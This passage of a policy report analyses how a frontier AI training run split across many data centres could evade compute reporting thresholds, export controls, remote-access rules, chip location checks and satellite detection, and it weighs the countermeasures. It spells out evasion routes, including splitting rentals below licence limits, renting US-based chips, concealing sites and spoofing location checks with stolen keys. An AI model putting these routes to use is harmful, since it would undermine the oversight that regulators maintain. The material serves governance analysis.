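If providers must report only workloads above 10^26 FLOP, a training run split into smaller workloads produces no reports to add up. Seferis and Fist therefore suggest setting the reporting threshold for providers below the threshold at which developers have legal duties. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest collecting information on workloads from about 10^24 FLOP.

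Their method has two stages. In the first, the provider compares each workload with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above any of them counts as potential training. A customer can also declare that it is training a model. Providers send the results to a central body under a code that replaces the customer's name. In the second stage, the central body adds up a customer's workloads if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data.

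In the five-provider example, each share is a hundred times the collection level, so all five providers would file a report. If the reports carried the same customer code and the traffic between the sites exceeded the limit, the central body would calculate a total of 5×10^26 FLOP.

The customer code is a weak point because the method Seferis and Fist describe examines one customer at a time. It would miss five companies with the same hidden owner unless the identity checks had uncovered the connection. Egan and Heim note that American financial regulators have struggled with shell companies for the same reason. They think a government team could investigate suspicious AI customers individually because there are so few.

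The limit on traffic is also hard to choose. With 4-bit updates spread over 500 batches, the example run exchanges about 2,000 times less data than it would with standard data parallelism. Customers who merely copy large datasets between clouds might also exceed a limit low enough to detect the run. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no communication. They considered this unproven at frontier scale, and it remains unproven for pre-training, but generating traces for reinforcement learning already comes close to working this way.

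The paper reasons from these scenarios and does not test the method on real cloud records. "Likely feasible" is fair for a customer that gives its true identity and synchronises often, but too optimistic for one determined to avoid detection. Kryś and colleagues warn that work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring is advancing too slowly for the risk.

### What wider reporting would cost

A reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover anyone who kept about 200 H100s busy for 100 days. That is far more customers than the handful who can train frontier models, and many would be running models for users or doing ordinary research. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few customers to be involved, which is much more plausible at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24.

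Better workload classification could reduce false alarms. Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A training run split across sites may be harder to classify, because one sign of large-scale training is that the cluster exchanges little data with the outside, and a site that synchronises with others may not show this sign.

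Broad coverage can become expensive, as it has in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme for a few dozen customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, and they expect the burden to fall mainly on large companies that can afford it. Lowering the reporting threshold would extend the scheme to smaller providers and customers. Heim and colleagues worry that such requirements could strengthen the largest cloud companies by making it harder for others to enter the market.

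Pooling reports also means that competitors share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a specific legal exemption, and point out that the antitrust authorities have already accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. A technique called private set intersection could limit what the companies reveal by letting two of them find the names on both their customer lists without disclosing the others.

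How much privacy customers lose depends mostly on whether the government wants to look inside a workload. Chip-hours and traffic volumes reveal something about a company's plans, but providers already collect them. Checking which data a customer trained on would require information that providers deliberately keep themselves from reading. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US government would raise serious constitutional concerns if it demanded encrypted user data or made providers build the means to decrypt it. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers direct access to code and data. They hope secure areas built into chips will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a workload and keep the rest secret.

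An American scheme would have limited reach over foreign providers, and even close allies disagree about data transfers. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, which would pass on some of the information. If some providers didn't report, the scheme would still catch a training run far above the threshold. But a run just above it could go undetected if even one provider were missing, as it could if a developer left a site out of its own report.

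## Export controls and the location of chips

Export controls don't depend on developers reporting their training runs, because the seller of a restricted chip needs a licence before shipping it. But the licence covers a hardware transaction, and a training run that uses chips in several countries may not involve a new transaction.

### What a licence covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides whether a sale needs a licence based on the chip, its destination, the company that will use it and sometimes the purpose. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the restrictions on China cover shipments into the country and sales to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. They apply again if somebody re-exports a chip from one foreign country to another or transfers it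 within a country.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, because halving the number of bits doubles the rate. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision that affected the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

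None of this describes a training run, which starts after delivery and can finish without any chip changing hands. Ansari observes that export controls depend on somebody being able to check how a buyer uses its chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing or pooling weaker chips. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

### The rules in late 2026

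The United States allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same peak rate as the H100 and more memory. Under conditions that BIS published in January (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must review every shipment before export. These conditions restrict the supply of chips, but not how many a buyer may use in one training run.

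*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November, Nvidia said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

**Data centres abroad.** In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance, so that trusted operators could receive chips without waiting for a licence each time. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sellers meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's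 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except when a transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

**The AI Diffusion Rule.** The November rule also formally ended the most ambitious attempt to control where AI chips go, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS issued in January 2025 under the outgoing Biden administration. The framework introduced a worldwide licensing system, controlled the weights of certain advanced models, and limited how much computing power many countries could receive. According to BIS, an approved company from one of a list of favoured countries could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries.

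The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but parts of it stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile still included instructions for applicants on calculating TPP for a country with its own allocation.

### Pooling chips held in several countries

Suppose a Japanese company owns 20,000 H100s in each of five allied countries. These 100,000 chips are enough for the example run, which needs about 97,500 with standard data parallelism. The company complied with the export rules when it bought the chips, and it exports no hardware when it links them. The United States therefore would not learn about the run through export controls and could not use them to stop it.

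A country cap wouldn't change this, because it limits what one country can do with chips on its own territory but not the size of a run. If each country could hold 50,000 H100s, two countries could together hold enough for the run, before counting the extra computing that low-communication training needs. Epoch AI's rule for that extra computing raises the requirement to about 112,000 across two sites, so the company would need a third country. The 25% limit on a company's holdings was harder to get round, because it added up all the chips outside the favoured countries. A company with 300,000 H100s in total could have placed only 75,000 there, however many countries it used.

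The Diffusion Rule might also have applied to the data that sites exchange. Distributed training repeatedly sends updates, and sometimes complete copies of the model, across borders. Its control on model weights could have required a licence for some of these transfers, although it covered only certain advanced models and may not have applied to unfinished ones. Holland & Knight report that BIS has removed this control and a related rule for models made abroad.

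Pooling matters most to export controls when one partner comes from a restricted country. Suppose a company in China trains one copy of a model on its own chips, a company in Singapore trains another, and they exchange updates every few hundred steps. The Chinese company never logs in to the Singapore chips, but it gets a model that those chips helped to train. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the November rule also covers remote access used to train models that are then supplied to companies in restricted countries. That wording might cover the partnership if the Singapore company rents its chips. If it owns them, the answer is less clear, because neither company is obviously renting computing from anyone else.

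### Renting chips from a restricted country

Until recently, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy advanced chips could apparently rent them elsewhere. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China.

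One of these deals became public in 2025. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. The article also mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

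The November rule restricts such rentals. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of this limit to about 750 H100s. That is roughly 0.6 MW of IT power at Fairwater Atlanta's efficiency, and less than a sixtieth of the cluster threshold in Order 14110. The INF Tech contract would have been about three times the limit even if its chips had been no faster than H100s, and they were a newer generation.

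The rule works through a chain of duties:

1. The supplier asks the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. A refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before it ships anything.
2. If no licence is needed, the supplier warns the data centre that one will be required should it later provide restricted customers with computing above the limit.
3. A data centre that changes its use in this way must get authorisation from BIS, even for chips it installed earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
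4. Operators that already served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

### Splitting a rental to stay below the limit

The remote-access rule can cover rentals spread across several data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cluster reporting, this definition doesn't appear to set a minimum network speed, so it might cover sites that exchange very little data.

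It is less certain whether the definition covers five unrelated operators that are connected only by the customer's own software and may know nothing about each other. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up linked sites.

The answer hardly matters for a training run the size of Grok 4. If a Chinese developer rented the hardware in equal shares at ten sites, each site would provide 9,750 H100s, about 13 times the limit. To stay below the limit at every site, the developer would need at least 129 unlinked sites, or more than 400 if Epoch AI's rule for the extra computing still holds at that scale.

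Memory is another obstacle. Training the 7.2-trillion-parameter model in the example takes about 115 terabytes of memory for each copy, and 750 H100s have only about 60. Several sites would have to share a copy, which requires frequent communication, or the developer would have to train a smaller model. Small rentals are much more useful for generating reinforcement learning traces. At 8 bits per parameter, the model's weights need only about 7 terabytes, so 750 H100s could run several copies at once. A developer could keep the training steps on chips in China and rent small amounts of capacity in many countries to generate the traces.

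Renting chips inside the United States may be a simpler way round the rule. The restriction applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS says it is aimed at overseas data centres. A chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, so a Chinese customer who rents it appears to fall outside the rule. The Commerce Department's unfinished proposal on customer identification would have been more relevant to such rentals. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, but according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse.

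### The legal basis and the bills in Congress

BIS may not have the legal power to regulate rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported new legislation on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule is probably easier to defend legally when it blocks a new shipment of chips than when it restricts the use of chips that a foreign company already owns.

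The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can license and penalise. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has its own version but doesn't appear to have passed it, and WilmerHale still described the bill as "proposed" in mid-November.

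Congress may settle the question through another bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and includes provisions against remote access. Eastland describes a sales ban lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one.

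| Measure | What it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sales to China | chips sold, relative to US sales | published January 2026; Nvidia has halted H200 shipments |
| AI Diffusion Rule | computing power by country and by company | never enforced, formally rescinded |
| Licences for five more countries | chips sent to those countries | in force |
| Remote-access rule | computing provided to restricted customers at one data centre or several linked ones | in force, open for comment until January 2027 |
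| Remote Access Security Act | remote use of controlled chips | passed by the House only |
| AI Overwatch Act | sales of advanced chips to China, and remote access | attached to the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | diversion of exported chips, through tracking | attached to the defence bill, not yet law |

### How to check where a chip is

All these rules depend on chips staying where the seller sent them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on its list of companies subject to special export restrictions, after months of investigation into suspected smuggling. Location verification would let an overseer check remotely where a chip is.

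The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The chip contains a secret key, and the overseer has a matching public key that can confirm the chip's signature but can't forge it. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
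3. The server confirms the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is at most about 100 km of fibre from the server. The overseer could lower this limit by subtracting the time the chip needs to sign, but only if the overseer knows the minimum signing time. With several servers, the limit for each one gives a circle around it, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

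A signal's round-trip time gives only an upper limit on distance, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. In NVIDIA's test between Chicago and northern Virginia, the 21-millisecond round trip would place the far end within 2,100 km, about twice the real distance. A precise check therefore needs a server nearby.

Network delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since the network may be congested. Delay also may not show which country a chip is in, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are within 100 km of Singapore.

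*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the chip's secret key as the main weakness. An owner who extracted the key could install it in an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer would answer on time while the chip was in another country. Chips would therefore probably need better protection against tampering. The paper cites several studies on this point, including Brass and Aarne (2024).

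Even a perfect location check shows only the area where a chip is, not what job it is running, who is renting it, or which other chips are working on the same run. If ten sites in ten allied countries shared the example run, every chip would pass. The chips that INF Tech rented would also pass, because they were in Indonesia, where the seller had sent them.

Location verification is still useful against a training run split across data centres, because it works equally well at sites of any size. *Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres work together as one.

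### Location checks in law and in practice

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland, the mechanism could track either location or inventory. The department might therefore accept an inventory system that relies on records the owner supplies, which would be a much weaker check than a timed, signed reply.

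Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking isn't feasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is much less reassuring about smuggling, because smugglers have no reason to run the software and a contract with Nvidia doesn't bind someone who bought the chips from a reseller.

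Chips already in use are harder to cover. According to *Mechanisms*, secure location checks will probably need newly made chips or an extra processor installed beside existing ones. Adding that processor requires finding the chips and getting access to them. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a more demanding feature, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Location checks may take less time to develop, but old chips would take just as long to go out of use.

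Low-communication training makes these older chips more useful to someone trying to avoid detection. A developer could combine batches of untracked chips in several places, even if their speeds differed. The example run needs about 97,500 H100s, an eighth of the capacity at Fairwater Atlanta. A tracking law that applies only to new exports would leave far more chips than that untracked for years. Until those chips wear out, overseers would need other evidence, such as sales records and chip registries. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

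### Controls on networking equipment

Governments could also restrict the equipment that connects chips. The original US controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and BIS dropped the data-transfer criterion in October 2023.

As training needs less bandwidth, such controls may lose force, depending on which connections they cover. Controls on connections between sites lose most of their force. In the ten-site example, low-communication training cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 2,000 or more. A control on the most powerful long-distance optical equipment might stop a run that synchronises after every batch. To stop a low-communication run, it would have to restrict equipment that ordinary data centres and telephone companies use.

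Chips within a site still need fast connections. Just holding one copy of the example model during training takes about 1,400 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and these chips have to exchange partial results constantly. DiLoCo reduces traffic between copies of the model but not within a copy. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls could focus on the networking equipment inside a server and on the bandwidth and latency of a chip's memory.

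This seems a better target than long-distance equipment, but a developer could work around it by training a smaller model that fits on fewer chips, or by using slower connections and letting its chips wait longer for data. The control would also do little to slow a developer that is generating reinforcement learning traces. And a government can't use it to slow only split runs, because a single large cluster needs the same connections.

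### Does distribution weaken export controls?

One argument that distributed training weakens export controls is that, if developers no longer need one large cluster, a country under those controls can assemble a frontier run from whatever chips it can buy, rent or smuggle in different places.

Kryś and colleagues reply that developers will still need just as many chips. They add that leading companies can adopt the same methods, and that fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which makes large quantities unaffordable for most developers. Low-communication methods also need extra computing, so the evidence on the number of chips favours export controls even more than their reply suggests. Splitting training across sites would burden a developer short of chips more than one with plenty.

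The reply doesn't fully answer the claim, because scattered chips that were useless for a large run can now contribute to one. Twenty batches of 500 H100s in different countries could once be used only as separate small clusters. With low-communication training, they might do some of the work of a single cluster of 10,000, if each batch has enough memory for the model. Export controls still limit the total number of chips, but dispersing a given number no longer reliably makes them less useful.

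How much distributed training helps a restricted developer depends on where the chips are. A company can usually put chips smuggled into China in one building, so it gains little from distributed training unless power or space is short. It gains more with rented chips, which it can't move. The November rule also applies to rented chips, and its limit is low enough to make combining small rentals for a frontier pre-training run impractical, if BIS can identify the customers.

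Licensing decisions could easily have a larger effect than distributed training. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. If Nvidia or AMD delivered them and they were as fast as H100s, Tencent could use them to complete the example run in about 65 days without splitting it.

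## What can be seen from outside when a run uses many mid-sized sites

Training reports, customer checks and export licences all depend on records kept by somebody who handles the chips. An observer without access to those records can still look for the buildings. If a run is split between sites, the observer has three tasks:

- Detection means finding out that a facility exists.
- Identification means establishing that it is an AI data centre and estimating its computing capacity.
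- Attribution means establishing which training run its chips are working on.

Most evidence helps with detection or identification and does little for attribution.

| Evidence | Detection | Identification | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | cleared land, new buildings | type and number of cooling units and generators | almost none |
| Thermal images | warm buildings | whether the site is operating | at most, sites that start and stop together |
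| Substations and grid filings | large new loads | a rough limit on power | none |
| Building and air-quality permits | address | generator capacity, floor plans | sometimes the owner or tenant |
| Fibre routes | little | little | which sites have fast links |
| Company statements | location | chip type and number | sometimes the user or the model |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make a similar distinction for states that monitor each other without cooperating. Satellites and intelligence work can show another country's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and electricity, but they cannot reliably show what the computers are calculating.

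### How Epoch AI turns cooling equipment into chips

The most detailed public attempt to identify AI data centres is Epoch AI's directory, which covers 96 of them with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of about 157 MW each. It counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

The first lead usually comes from news, company announcements or social media. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation.

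They then estimate the site's capacity in four steps:

1. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They calculate IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
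4. They work out the likely chip type from disclosures or from what the owner has been buying, and calculate number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

At Fairwater Atlanta, Epoch AI estimates 636 MW of IT power and assumes Nvidia B200 chips, which fits what is publicly known about the site. Nvidia rates the B200s in its GB200 servers at up to 1.2 kilowatts and about 5×10^15 8-bit operations per second. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74 for these servers, the calculation is:

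636 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 305,000 chips

305,000 × 5×10^15 ≈ 1.52×10^21 operations per second

1.52×10^21 ÷ 1.979×10^15 ≈ 769,000 H100-equivalents

The cooling model has done well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Across the sites with some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

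For Fairwater Atlanta, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 450 to 890 MW. The top of that range is about 250 MW above the central estimate, three times the 80 MW that the Grok 4-sized example needs with 8-bit training. An observer who knew every building on the campus could still be unable to tell whether the site held the hardware for another run of that size.

Analysts can make larger errors if they mistake one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

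By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's directory covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier it covered about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The rest isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The directory's coverage is therefore a poor guide to how likely a determined searcher would be to find a particular site.

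### A campus of 300 MW or more

A campus of this size is visible long before it can train anything. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need a few thousand construction workers, around two years of building and more land than 450 football pitches. At Fairwater Atlanta, builders began clearing land in April 2023 and the first two buildings were operating by October 2025, so anyone who bought occasional satellite images had about 30 months' warning. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are enough to measure the land area of the largest campuses, as Epoch AI has done for three of them.

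Images can also be used to check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and part of the building was still bare in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. Local campaigners took these photographs from a chartered aircraft, but the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images.

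Hiding a campus this large would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible for a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate the electricity without using the public grid. It would still have to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes concealing even 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult but doesn't rule it out.

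Attribution is much weaker. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of Fairwater Atlanta, and in May 2026 it did not know who would occupy two new buildings on the campus. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes Google's 237 MW site and lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. If analysts can't establish which part of a company uses a well-documented site, they are very unlikely to establish which model it is training there. Public knowledge of training at Prometheus comes from Meta's own announcements.

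An overseer can therefore expect to find a campus of 300 MW or more and estimate its capacity to within a factor of about 1.4. To learn what the company is training there, the overseer will usually need either disclosure from the company or access to the site.

### A site of about 16 MW

The running example uses ten sites of 16 MW if the developer trains in 16 bits, or five if it trains in 8 bits. With hardware like Fairwater Atlanta's, each site holds about 19,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms* estimates that an actual H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so a site filled with H100s would hold about 12,000. Epoch AI can usually narrow down the chip type from the owner's purchases, but not when the owner is unknown.

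Many other data centres are this big. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, made with 70% confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW. The estimate is probably low because it misses many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves, and developers have built more since. Electricity records would also pick up other large, steady users. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads.

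An intelligence agency could examine a thousand or so data centres one at a time, so a site already listed under its real owner's name gains little protection by being one of many. The developer has a better chance of hiding a site by keeping it off such lists or making it look like something else.

The evidence that observers can find sites of this size is encouraging but thin. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

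Cooling provides a physical reason for a boundary near 10 MW. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels. About 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A row of towers next to such a small building is therefore unusual.

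The classifier's results aren't enough to predict how it would perform in a real search. Koopmanschap and Barten give its true positive rate, which is the share of data centres it recognises, but not how many other buildings it flags by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads alongside ten real sites. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier is untested at the 8 MW each site would need if the developer in the example trained in 8 bits at ten sites.

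The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. It focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without distinctive features. It considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. A classifier did recognise every large site in a prepared set of images, but finding a data centre somewhere in a country is much harder. The caution seems justified until someone publishes a test on a whole region.

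Estimating a site's capacity is less of a problem once the site is known. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* estimates 33 MW and 32,000 H100-equivalents for a publicly announced site in Portugal, using the same methods as for the largest data centers.

**Recognising it as an AI site.** No published study appears to have measured how well outside observers can tell AI sites from ordinary data centres of this size. Clymer's classifier does an earlier step, which is to tell data centres from other buildings. Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres of this size and only the ten in the run are AI sites. A test that flagged 80% of AI sites and 5% of the rest would flag eight AI sites and about 50 others. In practice, many of the other 990 would also be AI sites, most of them serving ordinary customers.

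Thermal images would only partly help. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises clients that they will see data centres go live as it happens, though this is a sales claim. A thermal image could show that a supposedly working building is idle, or that a supposedly empty one is in use. But heat isn't specific to AI, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu also plans to monitor steel furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares.

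A developer that wanted to avoid notice could remove much of the evidence. It could use an existing industrial building, which would leave no cleared land to find. A cooling tower would stand out less on a larger building, since 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one. Some designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without visible fans, although Epoch expects this to become less practical as chips get hotter.

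A training site can also do without backup generators and the air-quality permits that come with them. Decoupled DiLoCo lets a site drop out and rejoin later, so a developer using it could accept the occasional power cut.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are "mostly detectable" if nobody hides them, but that observers can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the first figure rests on a single analysis. For a 16 MW site, this supports moderate confidence that a careful search would find an ordinary commercial facility, much less confidence that it would find a concealed one, and almost none that observers could connect either kind to a run.

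### The chance of finding ten sites

A split run gives observers more than one chance. Suppose they recognise each of ten sites as an AI data centre with probability 0.2, and that success at one site doesn't affect the others. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. Then:

chance of recognising at least one = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

chance of recognising all ten = 0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million

On average, observers would recognise two sites, with only about a 3% chance of recognising five or more. They would therefore have a good chance of finding a single lead, but almost no chance of finding enough sites to add up the whole run.

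Splitting the run further helps the developer only if the chance of recognising each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. With 20 sites and a chance of 0.1 at each, the probability of recognising at least one is still 88%. The classifier results suggest that the chance could fall that fast somewhere below 10 MW. With 40 sites of 4 MW and a chance of 0.02 at each, the probability drops to 55%, but the developer has to build and staff 40 sites.

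The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that sites are independent. A developer will probably use the same design at every site, and if that design hides one site from observers, it may hide them all. All three cases below keep the average chance per site at 0.2.

| How the ten outcomes are related | At least one recognised | All ten recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.2 at each site | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
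| Even odds that the design hides every site; otherwise 0.4 at each | 50% | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Same outcome at every site | 20% | 20% |

A shared design makes observers more likely to miss every site, but it also makes the rest easier to find once one is discovered. Epoch AI, for example, recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi from those in Indiana. Permits, landlords and fibre contracts can also connect sites, and Epoch AI's analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus nearby. Sites scattered across several countries, in rented buildings of different kinds, would have fewer such connections, so the chance of finding one would depend less on whether others had been found.

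With B200s, 8-bit arithmetic and 30% efficiency, a 16 MW site could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With H100s and 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 3×10^25. Either total would exceed the EU's training threshold if it all went into one model. But the site may instead be serving a finished model to customers, and its buildings look the same from outside whether it is working alone or with nine other sites.

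The timing of activity at different sites is only weak evidence that they are training together. SatVu hopes that a future group of satellites will pass over a site up to 20 times a day, or about once every 72 minutes. The ten-site example completes a batch every 15 seconds, far too often for satellite images to capture each one. The images might show that several sites started up or went idle in the same week, which would be suggestive if observers already had a list of suspected sites.

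Finding a site is therefore most useful as a starting point for investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that images will work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Employees or purchase records may lead investigators from one site to the next.

### A room with a few racks

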